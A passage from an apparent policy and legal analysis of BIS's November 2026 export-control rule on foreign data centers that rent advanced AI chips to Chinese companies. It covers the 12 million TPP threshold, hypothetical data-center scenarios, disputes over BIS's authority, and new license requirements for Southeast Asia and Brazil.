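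|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | about 1 million (implied) | 2.8 million | more than a third |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 24% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 1.2 million | about 6 million (implied) | about a fifth |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 31% |

The 2026 estimates roughly agree that China rented about a million H100-equivalents, and differ mainly on how much computing power it had in total. Analysts may well be relying on the same few visible sites in Johor and Batam, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. If Chinese companies also rented a lot of capacity in places nobody was tracking, all the estimates would be too low.

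*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents of computing power. The upper figure is almost twice the Institute for Progress's total for all of China's AI computing power. King notes that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be increasing China's computing power by more than 60 percent. Nobody outside the cloud companies can rule this out, because the government never required those companies to report their foreign customers.

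Forecasts of growth also differ. The research firm SemiAnalysis had expected the big Chinese internet companies to double their leasing abroad by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, while the Institute for Progress expected rented capacity to almost triple in little more than a year. The gap is partly because SemiAnalysis measured electricity, and newer chips do more calculations per watt. The two also counted different groups of customers.

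Rented chips probably mattered more to the leading Chinese AI developers than their quarter of the total suggests. They tend to be newer than Chinese-made chips and sit in larger clusters, which makes them better suited to training the most advanced models. ChinaTalk estimates that they made up a third of the computing power China could use for such training, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, though it calls its numbers illustrative. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of training on Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese companies. BIS has never approved Blackwell chips for China, so those companies must have rented them or used smuggled ones.

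## The November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies

On November 15, 2026, BIS announced the rule that settled, at least for future deals, whether an arrangement like Aolani's needs a license. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the White House, had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale took this unusual credit as a sign that officials had disagreed over whether to issue the rule. BIS published the text in the Federal Register on November 19 as document 2026-23529.

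The new control, in section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center abroad that rents Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. It also requires a license to start renting them that much from chips already in place. BIS did not forbid the rentals themselves. It called the control "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed a license to receive the chips abroad.

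### What needs a license

The control covers the chips in 3A090, the servers in 4A090, and the associated software and technology. It also covers the ".z" paragraphs, which BIS uses for goods listed elsewhere on the control list, such as encryption equipment, that contain a controlled AI chip or perform as well as one. Morrison Foerster notes that the control excludes 3A090.c, the high-bandwidth memory that chipmakers stack next to the processor. The control also excludes chips below the 3A090 thresholds. By the published thresholds, these include the H20, so a data center could rent any number of H20s to Chinese companies without a license under 744.24.

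The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. BIS made no exception for sites that American companies run, so an American cloud company's servers in Ireland fall under the same requirement as a start-up's servers in Malaysia. The requirement does not cover chips in the United States, because they have not been exported.

The relevant customers are covered companies, meaning those with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. This includes the Paris office of a Beijing company but not the Shanghai office of a French company.

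BIS wrote that the access may be "to or for" a covered company, and may be direct or indirect. Access through a reseller therefore counts, as does access by someone else working on the company's behalf. Under the guidance of May 2025, a seller had to worry about Chinese customers only if it knew of a link to weapons or military intelligence. Under section 744.24, a Chinese company that rents enough chips is covered whether it uses them to forecast the weather, detect credit-card fraud or train a language model. BIS exempted only commercial recommender systems.

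The amount is "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" at one data center or across linked ones. This measures the access that covered companies get, regardless of the data center's size. A site with 100,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to a Chinese company is below the limit, while a site with 1,000 that rents out 800 is above it. WilmerHale interprets the limit as applying to the combined access of all covered companies at a site. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity", in the singular, which could mean that each customer has its own limit. Relying on that reading would be risky for an operator with two Chinese tenants of 400 H100s each, because their combined access would exceed the limit.

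The limit also does not depend on how long a company rents the chips. A company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend has access to the same aggregate TPP as one that rents them for three years.

Once a data center exceeds the limit, the rule also affects its other customers. According to the text quoted in the National Law Review, the seller needs a license if the item is going to a data center that "is providing or will provide" that much access. Read literally, this covers every controlled chip for the site, including a replacement GPU for a Portuguese university that rents space there.

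### Twelve million TPP in hardware

BIS did not convert the limit into numbers of chips, but the National Law Review did, by dividing 12 million by each product's TPP. For the H100 and H200, 12,000,000 / 15,832 is just under 758, so 757 chips are below the limit and 758 are above it. With eight GPUs per server, 94 servers are below the limit and 95 are above it.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most units within the limit | Units that exceed it |
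|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300, the B200's successor | 54,000 | 222 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 4 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 3 | 4 |

Five GB200 racks are a small order for the industry. They would cost about $25 million at roughly $70,000 per chip, the reported price of the Aolani systems. The 500 racks planned for ByteDance come to about 1.3 billion TPP, 108 times the limit. In May 2025, BIS advised extra checks for data centers larger than 10 megawatts. The limit is about a ninth of the computing power that a 10-megawatt data center can hold.

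It is less clear whether 12 million TPP is low enough to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, which is BIS's stated purpose. At 16-bit precision, the limit amounts to 750,000 trillion operations per second. A customer at the limit would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights. That rules out the largest training runs. But DeepSeek's final run for V3, which took 57 days on 2,048 H800s, would take about five months on 757, the most that fit under the limit. A company could therefore still train a comparable late-2024 model at a single site without the data center operator needing a license under section 744.24.

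### When the tenant changes

Suppose an operator in Spain buys 1,000 B200s in 2027 to serve Spanish banks and hospitals. The seller needs no license. Two years later one of the banks leaves, and a Chinese video company offers to rent 500 of the chips, which total 18 million TPP. The chips would stay in their racks and the operator would still own them, so nothing would be exported in the ordinary sense.

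BIS treats this case as a transfer within a country, a term that already covered a change in an item's use. The new rule applies this to tenants, so a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" is a transfer (in-country). The Spanish operator therefore has to get a license before the video company's access begins. The same duty applies to an operator that took no part in the original export, such as one that bought the servers second-hand.

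The rule also covers existing tenants. A Chinese customer that grows from 300 B200s to 400 crosses the limit, and the operator would need a license before adding the chips that put it over. The license requirement would also seem to apply if a Chinese group bought a German tenant that already rented 400, even though the operator had done nothing and might first learn of the purchase from news reports.

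BIS requires sellers to tell operators about this duty, so an operator that has been notified can hardly claim later that it did not know about the rule. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that ships without a license must tell the recipient that providing more than 12 million TPP to covered companies would require one, and that whoever starts providing that much must apply for it. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) adds that the supplier must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers.

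This approach lets BIS regulate a rental without calling it an export. In 2014, BIS reaffirmed its 2009 advice on cloud computing, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Wiley concludes that the new rule narrows that advice considerably but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it.

BIS also limited the exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American content. According to Holland & Knight, Note 2 to the new control bars anyone from using the exemption if they have reason to know that the product will end up in a prohibited use. For example, a Japanese company that built a few B200s into a much more expensive machine could not rely on the exemption if it had reason to know that the machine would be used that way.

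### What a seller must learn about its customer's customers

A seller needs a license only if it has "knowledge", in the EAR's broad sense, that the chips are going to a data center over the limit. Taking a customer's word if there were no red flags worked tolerably when the main question was who would receive the goods, but it is much less reliable when whether a license is needed depends on the data center's tenants, whom the seller never meets and whose names operators rarely publish.

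BIS describes the evidence it expects from sellers in Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1). The seller has to obtain information about the data center's own "know your customer" checks, keep it, and be able to give it to BIS. These checks must go beyond tenants' addresses and determine whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS explained that it wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". For example, a Chinese company could turn its cloud business into a separate firm headquartered in Singapore, with no formal parent, while the same shareholders kept control. A check of the new firm's ownership would reveal a problem that a check of its headquarters would miss.

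The note creates a difficulty because the license requirement depends on headquarters, not ownership. If a Chinese fund holds 30 percent of a Dutch tenant's shares, the data center has to discover and report the fund, but the tenant and its parent are still headquartered in the Netherlands. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day goes further and describes the restricted customers as including any company that persons in these countries own or control. If Jones Day is right, the license requirement covers more companies than its main sentence suggests. Until BIS clarifies the point, a careful seller would probably ask who appoints the Dutch company's management before shipping.

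If a data center operator declines to give sufficient information, or cannot, BIS treats this as a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the seller resolves it before going ahead. A seller that doesn't resolve it in practice needs a license, just as if the operator had admitted to having a large Chinese tenant.

This reverses the old incentives. Previously, if an operator kept its tenant list private and nothing else looked suspicious, the seller could truthfully say it knew of no Chinese customer, and the operator still got its chips. Now an operator that says nothing may lose its supply. BIS had already warned sellers against "self-blinding", but it had to show that a seller avoided the facts on purpose. Under Note 3, the missing answer is enough to create the presumption.

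Honest operators may find it hard to disclose their tenants, because many cloud contracts contain confidentiality clauses. Under the note, an operator barred from naming its tenants is in the same position as one that refuses. The seller can still try to resolve the red flag, perhaps by asking for the tenants' consent or an outside auditor's statement, but it is unclear how much of this BIS will accept. Large operators can probably add disclosure terms to new contracts fairly easily, since they need the chips and their competitors have the same problem.

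The rule also lets BIS notify companies, individually or by amending the EAR, that particular items present an unacceptable risk of ending up in a restricted data center. After such a notice, a seller needs a license for those items regardless of what it has found out for itself.

### Three data centers

The following sites are hypothetical. All are in European countries where BIS does not require a license because of the destination, though it now does for Malaysia, so whether a license is needed depends only on the tenants.

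For example, an operator in Portugal has 300 servers with eight H100s each. It rents 90 of them to a Chinese game developer, a total of 720 chips and 11.4 million TPP. A supplier wants to ship the operator another 20 servers for Portuguese customers. If the operator shows the supplier its customer checks, the supplier can ship without a license but must pass on the notice about changes of use. The operator can also rent the Chinese developer four more servers. A fifth would bring the total to 12.03 million TPP, which is over the limit, and the operator would need a license.

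The answer would be different if the operator had only 100 servers and rented the same 90 to the developer, even though the access would still be below 12 million TPP. BIS now says that its 2023 control on chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent also covers a data center where such a company uses more than 50 percent of the computing power. On that reading, which some lawyers contest, the supplier would need a license however small the site was. An operator therefore has to check both how much computing power its Chinese tenants rent and their share of the total.

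A cloud company has one data center in Sweden and another in Finland. At each site, a Chinese company rents 50 servers, which hold 400 H100s and total 6.3 million TPP. Neither site exceeds the limit on its own. If they are "linked data centers", BIS adds their TPP together, and the total of 12.7 million exceeds the limit.

Sites are linked if they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". Morrison Foerster mentions balancing workloads and replicating data between sites as signs of this. BIS includes sites with only a digital link, so they do not need a dedicated cable. If the cloud company's software sends a customer's job to whichever site has free chips, the two sites probably count as one. A supplier shipping a few servers to Finland would then need a license because of a tenant in Sweden, and it would have to ask about the Swedish site to find out. If the company runs the sites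 separately and each customer can use only one, both stay under the limit.

Large cloud companies may have trouble with this definition, because much of what they sell is capacity pooled across sites. Under a broad reading, most of a company's foreign data centers could count as one unit, with one allowance of 757 H100s for all its Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the capacity that serves those customers from the rest.

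An operator in Norway rents 1,000 H100s (15.8 million TPP) to a German software company with German owners. The software company uses them to train a driver-assistance model for a Chinese carmaker. The carmaker never logs in to the Norwegian servers.

The computing power is nevertheless "for" the carmaker. BIS's introduction to the rule describes almost this case, in which a customer from outside the D:5 countries trains "SI models" (BIS's name for AI models) for a D:5 company, takes part in training them, or provides such models to it. A supplier that knows about the project needs a license to send more chips to Norway. If the German company started the work after the chips arrived, the operator needs a license.

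The supplier might not know about the Chinese client. The German company would pass the ownership check in Note 3, because no Chinese person owns or controls it, so the supplier would have to look beyond the tenant to its clients. If the German company had announced the partnership in a press release, the supplier could hardly deny being aware of a high probability that the data center would serve a Chinese company. If the contract was secret, the supplier could probably ship lawfully, and the operator might not know about it either.

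The last part of BIS's description, on providing models to a D:5 company, could reach furthest. Jones Day's summary also includes training models that the developer then supplies to such companies, and doesn't limit this to models built for that purpose. If the German company trained one general model on those 1,000 chips for customers worldwide and sold a copy to a bank in Shanghai, a strict reading could put the whole training cluster over the limit. A narrower reading would count only the computing power used for the Chinese customer, which seems closer to BIS's concern. BIS's description appears in the introduction to the rule, so much may depend on how BIS applies it.

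### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted computing power for commercial recommender systems, saying that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to companies like ByteDance, whose best-known product is a recommendation feed used worldwide.

According to Holland & Knight, BIS's definition for the exemption covers only tools built and used solely to rank, filter or recommend commercial items and content, by criteria such as a user's earlier behavior and purchases. WilmerHale adds that the definition excludes any system that generates new content. A program that chooses which shoes to show a customer qualifies unless it also writes the descriptions of the shoes. ByteDance could therefore rent chips under the exemption to run its video feed but not a chatbot.

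The exemption is less clear for a data center with mixed uses. For example, ByteDance might rent 2,000 H100s at one site for its feed and 100 more for a chatbot. Holland & Knight describes the exemption as applying to the computing power that a data center provides exclusively for recommendations. On that description, BIS would leave out the 2,000 chips and count only the 100, which are far below the limit. WilmerHale describes the exemption as applying when the data center provides computing power *only* for a recommender system, so the operator might lose the exemption for all 2,100 chips because of the 100 used for the chatbot.

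Anyone relying on the exemption has to file a report with BIS under section 744.24(b)(2). BIS publishes the filing instructions on its website and warns that they may change. The reports give BIS the government's first record of which data centers serve Chinese companies on a large scale. BIS can also compare a report with later evidence if a company uses the chips for another purpose. But the data center still has to find out whether the customer is telling the truth, and the same chips can run a video feed during the day and train a language model at night.

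### Applying for a license

No license exception is available under section 744.24 unless BIS provides otherwise. A company over the limit must apply for a license, and BIS reviews each application case by case, with no presumption for or against it.

On paper, the rule now gives Chinese companies that rent chips better prospects than those that want to own them. BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants H200s for its own data center abroad. The advantage may be small for a tenant that takes up most of a site, because the operator would then also need a license under the 2023 control, as BIS interprets it. It could matter more for a company that rents 2,000 chips from a large cloud provider with thousands of other customers.

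Case-by-case review also lets officials use the rule as a near-ban or as a reporting system with a few refusals. BIS granted large numbers of H200 licenses for China under the same kind of review.

### Dates for existing providers and shipments

The rule has applied to new shipments and new tenants since November 19, 2026. Sellers whose goods were already on the way on that date may finish the delivery under the old rules by December 19 if the shipment meets certain conditions.

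The change-of-use provision does not clearly cover data centers that already served large Chinese tenants, because their use of the chips had not changed. BIS therefore addressed them separately in section 744.24(b)(3). To continue serving those tenants, they must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition this license would lift. Normally a license permits something that the EAR would otherwise forbid, such as a shipment, but here the chips are already in place and the tenant already has access. The threat of "future" restrictions suggests that an operator that ignores the deadline might be cut off from new chips without having violated the rules by continuing to serve the tenant. But an operator over the limit already needs a license for new chips, so the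 threat adds nothing unless BIS has stronger measures in mind. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS says it may add foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them.

BIS also requires existing providers of "significant" computing power to obtain the license, but does not define "significant" in that provision. WilmerHale assumes it means more than 12 million TPP, as in the rest of the section.

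The deadline is also tight because BIS wrote that providers must *obtain* the license within 90 days, so applying by then might not be enough. If BIS takes as long as it did over Nvidia's H200 licenses, an operator that applied on the first day could reach February 17 without an answer, and would then have to choose between cutting off a tenant and risking its supply of chips. Operators whose contracts let them end service when US export controls change are in a better position than those that promised several years of uninterrupted access.

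Companies can submit comments on the rule to BIS until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold level and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects. Existing providers must comply about four weeks after the comment period ends, which leaves BIS little time to amend the rule first.

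## The dispute over past rentals and over Commerce's authority

In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS also wrote that since 2023 sellers had needed a license to supply chips to a data center that worked mainly for a Chinese company. Many sellers and data center operators had assumed no license was needed. Lawyers also question whether Congress gave BIS the power to impose everything in the new rule.

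### What "for an entity" meant

The claim concerns the 2023 control in section 744.23 on advanced chips "for an entity" with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that the control "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments in which such a company is the consignee or end user. BIS says it also covers shipments on the company's behalf, for example when the company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or when it was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data center, with more than 50 percent of the total computing power.

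BIS's argument about rentals has four steps:

1. The 2023 text covers chips sent *for* a Chinese company, which is broader than chips sent *to* one.
2. Chips can be for a company that only rents them, even though someone else owns and houses them.
3. They are for that company, at the least, when it uses more than half of the data center's computing power.
4. A seller that knew of such a tenant and shipped without a license therefore broke the law.

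The wording supports BIS's distinction between "for" and "to". If the control had covered only companies that take delivery, a Chinese buyer could have avoided it by having a friendly firm in Kuala Lumpur accept the shipment.

The claim that chips can be "for" a tenant is much more doubtful, mainly because of BIS's own actions. Its example in 2023 was a cloud provider headquartered in China, which would normally own its chips. In the same rule, it asked cloud companies how it might regulate customers who rent, which suggests it did not think the rule already did so. In May 2025 it warned sellers about Chinese cloud customers only in connection with weapons and military intelligence. Its May 31, 2026 guidance on Chinese companies abroad still did not settle whether a tenant counted.

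The 50 percent figure is new. As the National Law Review notes, the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing delivered as a service, or a share of it. A seller in 2024 could not have known that it might matter whether a tenant had more than half of a site. BIS also introduced its examples with "e.g.", so it may think that other arrangements count too, such as one in which a tenant with 40 percent of a site paid for the chips in advance.

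The test depends on a tenant's share of the site, so BIS's claim about past rentals matters more for clusters built around one Chinese customer than for large clouds with many tenants. Aolani's Malaysian project was reportedly built around ByteDance.

Sellers have another defense for shipments after January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule narrowed the published text of section 744.23 to the weaker 3A090.b chips. To penalize someone for shipping Blackwell chips in early 2026, BIS would have to show that the 2023 control still applied to those chips despite the published text, and that it covered rentals.

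### BIS's older advice

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes from BIS's 2009 advice on cloud computing that, before November 2026, US controls did not bar data centers from serving customers in countries where the chips themselves would have needed a license. Jones Day says the new rule addresses a gap. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says more cautiously that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review calls the prohibition retroactive.

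These firms advise the companies that BIS might penalize, so their agreement is unsurprising. But they describe how both BIS and the industry had acted for years.

BIS can reasonably answer that the 2009 advice dealt with a different transaction. Under that advice, the service Aolani provides when ByteDance logs in to its racks is outside the EAR. But Aivres is sending goods when it ships the racks to Aolani, and BIS can make a license for goods depend on who will benefit from them. On this theory, the seller needed the license, although an operator that reexported the chips could also be liable.

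This answer explains how BIS's reading could fit the text, but not why BIS said nothing about it for three years while operators in Johor built data centers for Chinese tenants. BIS's purchaser example is easier to defend than the 50 percent test. If a Chinese company chose the racks, negotiated the price and had an operator buy them in return for a lease that covered their full cost, most people would say the operator bought them for the Chinese company.

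### What companies that relied on the advice now face

BIS wrote that violators "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", an established procedure in which a company reports its own violation in the hope of a lighter penalty. Mondaq's *BIS Announces Key Updates To Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process* reported in 2024 that a disclosure can halve the maximum penalty. That maximum is generally twice the value of the goods, so the penalty for an unlicensed $2.5 billion order could reach $5 billion without a disclosure and $2.5 billion with one.

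Failing to disclose a significant violation can also increase the penalty, because BIS made it an aggravating factor in September 2024, according to Mondaq's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process And Penalty Guidelines*. A full disclosure normally includes a review of the past five years, which would cover every shipment since the 2023 control took effect. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it could seek one for even the earliest of these shipments until late 2028.

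A company that thinks BIS is wrong can disclose while disputing that it broke the law, but this gives BIS the names, dates and quantities it would need for a case. It can also say nothing, but then it risks a higher penalty if BIS's reading prevails. Mondaq's *Bigger Fish To Fry* reported in 2024 that the vast majority of disclosures end in a warning letter or a letter saying that BIS will take no action. But many of those disclosures concerned paperwork errors, and BIS is unlikely to treat a thousand-chip cluster for a Chinese AI developer as leniently.

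Data centers could be harmed even if they missed no filing themselves. If BIS is right about the 2023 control, the ban on servicing unlawfully exported goods applies, and a server maker might need BIS's permission to replace a failed GPU in Johor or patch the software that runs it. The 2024 changes let anyone request this permission, including companies not involved in the violation. Under the same changes, a company that has disclosed a violation need only notify BIS before returning the goods to the United States. It is unclear whether BIS's May 2026 permission to keep using chips already delivered covers chips whose export BIS now considers unlawful because of a tenant.

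The February deadline for existing data centers adds to the problem, because an operator's license application will presumably describe its Chinese tenants. If one of them uses most of the site, the operator will give BIS evidence against its supplier.

BIS could not easily punish everyone. Criminal cases require proof of a willful violation, which would be hard to establish against a company that followed BIS's published advice. BIS's list of aggravating factors includes prior notice and reason to know, and an honest seller could argue that it had neither. A seller whose emails show that it set up an operator to hide a Chinese buyer would have a much weaker defense.

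### Whether a new tenant is a transfer

ECRA defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. BIS argues that the chips' end use changes when a data center in Spain, for example, starts renting a large cluster to a Chinese company.

WilmerHale objects that BIS appears to be regulating a service that non-Americans provide, and finds it unclear whether ECRA supports every part of the rule. The customer changes, but the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, so it is harder to say that anything has happened to the item itself.

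The dispute is over what "end use" means. If it means only what a machine does, a rented server's end use is to supply computing power, whoever rents it, but if it includes the purpose or the beneficiary, the end use changes with the tenant. BIS's older controls support the broader reading. Under them, a machine tool switched from making car parts to making missile parts has a new end use even if it never leaves the factory, and an owner who knows of the change may need a license.

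In that example, though, the product changes. Under section 744.24, a Spanish hospital and a Chinese hospital could run the same software on the same chips, and only the Chinese one could trigger the license requirement. Critics can fairly object that, by this reasoning, a Malaysian printer with an American press might "transfer" the press with every new customer. BIS could answer that a change matters only after it has written the prohibited use into the regulations, as it has done here. This limits the consequences but lets BIS decide how far its own power extends.

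BIS would find it harder to rely on the words "end user". The EAR defines an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, and a cloud tenant uses the chips but never receives them. Critics can also point to ECRA's control on activities, which covers only Americans and only purposes such as weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. One could infer from these limits that Congress did not intend BIS to regulate what a Spanish company does for its customers.

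BIS's authority is more doubtful for some parts of the rule than for others. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) distinguishes the controls on physical chips from the restrictions on their use once they are abroad. A license requirement for new shipments fits easily within ECRA, because sending an American server abroad is an export however the server is later used. The requirement for a new tenant depends on a broad reading of "end use."

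BIS's argument is weakest for customers who were already renting the chips. Neither the use nor the user has changed, so there is no transfer even under BIS's theory. That may be why BIS threatened only "future export restrictions".

### The bill BIS supported

BIS had earlier advocated the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend ECRA to cover remote access. Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale thinks BIS apparently assumed it needed a change in the law. Critics infer that BIS lacks power over remote access, since otherwise it would not have needed the bill.

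The bill is weaker evidence that BIS lacks authority than it looks, because agencies often ask for explicit authority to avoid a lawsuit over powers they believe they have. The bill would also give BIS more authority than it claimed in November, since it would cover chips in Virginia and would not depend on a change of use. Courts are wary of reading much into a bill that Congress has not enacted. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court counted Congress's repeated refusal to adopt similar programs against an agency. But Congress has not rejected this bill, which the House passed by a large majority and the Senate has not voted on.

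BIS's support for the bill is harder to reconcile with its claim about past rentals. The bill's sponsors said Chinese companies could legally rent chips and should not be able to. If the largest tenants had needed licensed chips since 2023, BIS could have said so while Congress was debating the problem, and then asked for the bill to cover smaller tenants and American data centers.

If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

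### A BIS rule that BIS did not write

The press release announcing the rule describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

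The wording looks like a disclaimer, and the reporting supports this. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) describes months of pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who got his way hours before he and the President left for Asia. It calls the rule a defeat for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had wanted a less restrictive approach than Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. When reporters asked President Trump about the split, he said that one view was "you don't want to insult China", the other was to do what was necessary, and neither was right or wrong.

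The two sides had also clashed over companies suspected of diverting chips to China. Citing six unnamed sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Trump had approved action in May, in August and on November 5, and that Lutnick and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had resisted each time. In the Oval Office on November 5, Lutnick reportedly warned that the curbs would start a trade war. Commerce denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick at a meeting earlier that day. Bessent made his complaint public on November 13, when he told CNBC that "Commerce has the pen", according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Two days later BIS released a rule that others had drafted.

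Bessent also said in November that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He seems to have objected more to the rentals and suspected smuggling than to licensed sales of the H200, so the dispute was not simply between hawks and doves.

The split could affect how the rule works, because BIS will handle the license applications and the Treasury has no right to review them. Case-by-case review therefore leaves a good deal of discretion to Commerce, which had resisted the policy. Lutnick agreed to testify on December 10 before the Senate Banking Committee, which also has the remote-access bill, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

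### How a company could challenge the rule in court

Congress exempted BIS's work under ECRA from the usual provisions for judicial review, so a company cannot ask a court to strike down the rule as arbitrary. It can still claim that BIS acted entirely outside its powers. Changji Esquel Textile, a Chinese company, tried this after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labor. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing, holding that the agency must have violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, not just made an arguable mistake.

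Under that standard, BIS would probably win on new shipments and new tenants, because ECRA does not clearly prohibit treating a change of tenant as a change of end use. A challenge to the 90-day deadline would have better prospects on the merits, but a court might call it premature until BIS restricted someone.

A company could also wait for BIS to seek a penalty and then defend itself, first before an administrative law judge and possibly later in federal court. The dispute over past rentals would most naturally reach a court this way. An American server maker could argue that the Constitution forbids punishing it without fair notice of what the law required. A Malaysian operator would have more trouble with that argument because the Supreme Court has held that foreigners outside the United States generally have no constitutional rights.

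How much courts would defer to BIS depends on what it is interpreting. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges would decide for themselves what ECRA means by a transfer. BIS would still have an advantage in close cases because claims like Esquel's must meet a strict test.

*Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) is the leading case on when courts defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation, such as the phrase "for an entity". Courts defer only if the text is truly ambiguous and the reading reflects the agency's expertise and its "fair and considered judgment". They do not defer to a new reading that unfairly surprises the people the agency regulates. In 2012 the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Labor Department's new reading of its overtime rules, which the department tried to apply to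 drug companies after decades of never objecting to their practice. Sellers of AI chips could also claim unfair surprise for the years from 2023 to 2026. They could also quote BIS's press release announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which makes it hard for BIS to present the preamble as its own expert judgment.

It is unconfirmed whether anyone had sued by early December 2026. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider raising their concerns with BIS directly, through trade associations, or in comments on the rule. Many of the companies with the strongest complaints will need licenses from BIS, which gives them a reason to approach the agency before going to court.

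## Licenses for Southeast Asia, Brazil and the Gulf

The second part of the November 2026 rule is an ordinary license requirement based on where the goods are going, so lawyers who question BIS's authority over rented computing power have less to object to in it. Since November 19, 2026, sellers have needed a license to ship advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS wrote that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Shipments to a company in Johor with no Chinese parent now need a license even if all the company's customers are Malaysian.

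### What the requirement covers

WilmerHale notes that the requirement applies however the buyer uses the chips. It covers shipments "to or within" the five countries, so a Thai company that sells its used servers to another Thai company also needs a license. A company that only keeps using chips it already has does not need one under this provision.

Small buyers are worse off than they would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule would have let a university in Bangkok buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. BIS has abolished that exception, so the university would apparently need a license even for a single server. Large buyers may do better, because BIS no longer plans to limit how many chips a country can import. It could approve 100,000 H100s for one Malaysian company, twice what the old rule would have allowed the whole country under ordinary licenses.

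BIS reviews applications case by case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the destination country's export controls work, and how much that country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. The applicant can do little about the last two. Even if a Malaysian operator knows all its customers, BIS could refuse it a license because Malaysia's government inspects too few shipments. BIS may hope that companies will press their governments for stricter controls.

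On paper, this review is less favorable than the one for countries that have needed licenses since 2023. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports a presumption of approval for groups D:1 and D:4, which cover countries such as Saudi Arabia. A Saudi operator therefore has a better formal chance of approval than a Singaporean one, although BIS uses the D groups for countries it has concerns about.

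### The exclusion for American companies

No license is necessary under this provision if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. In return, the supplier has to report its shipments to BIS every month under a new section of the EAR, 743.10. National Law Review lists what each report must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
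- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product's name, stock number and exact paragraph on the control list; and
- its TPP, the quantity and the date.

Reports are due on the first business day of the following month, which can be the day after delivery. BIS can multiply TPP by quantity to calculate how much computing power each American company is building up in each country. But the reports cover only deliveries, so BIS won't learn from them who rents the chips or whether the chips are still in the same building a year later.

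The wording of the exclusion may also leave a gap, because a company qualifies if it has either its headquarters in the United States or an American parent. Read literally, this would let a company headquartered in Texas but owned by a Malaysian group receive chips in Johor without a license. BIS would see the Malaysian parent in the monthly reports, but the reports by themselves don't stop the shipment. A Chinese group could not use this gap, because the 2023 control on buyers with Chinese parents still applies.

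### Two orders for Johor

Suppose two companies in Johor each order 800 H100s in a hundred servers, as in the earlier example. One is the local subsidiary of an American cloud provider, and the other is Malaysian-owned.

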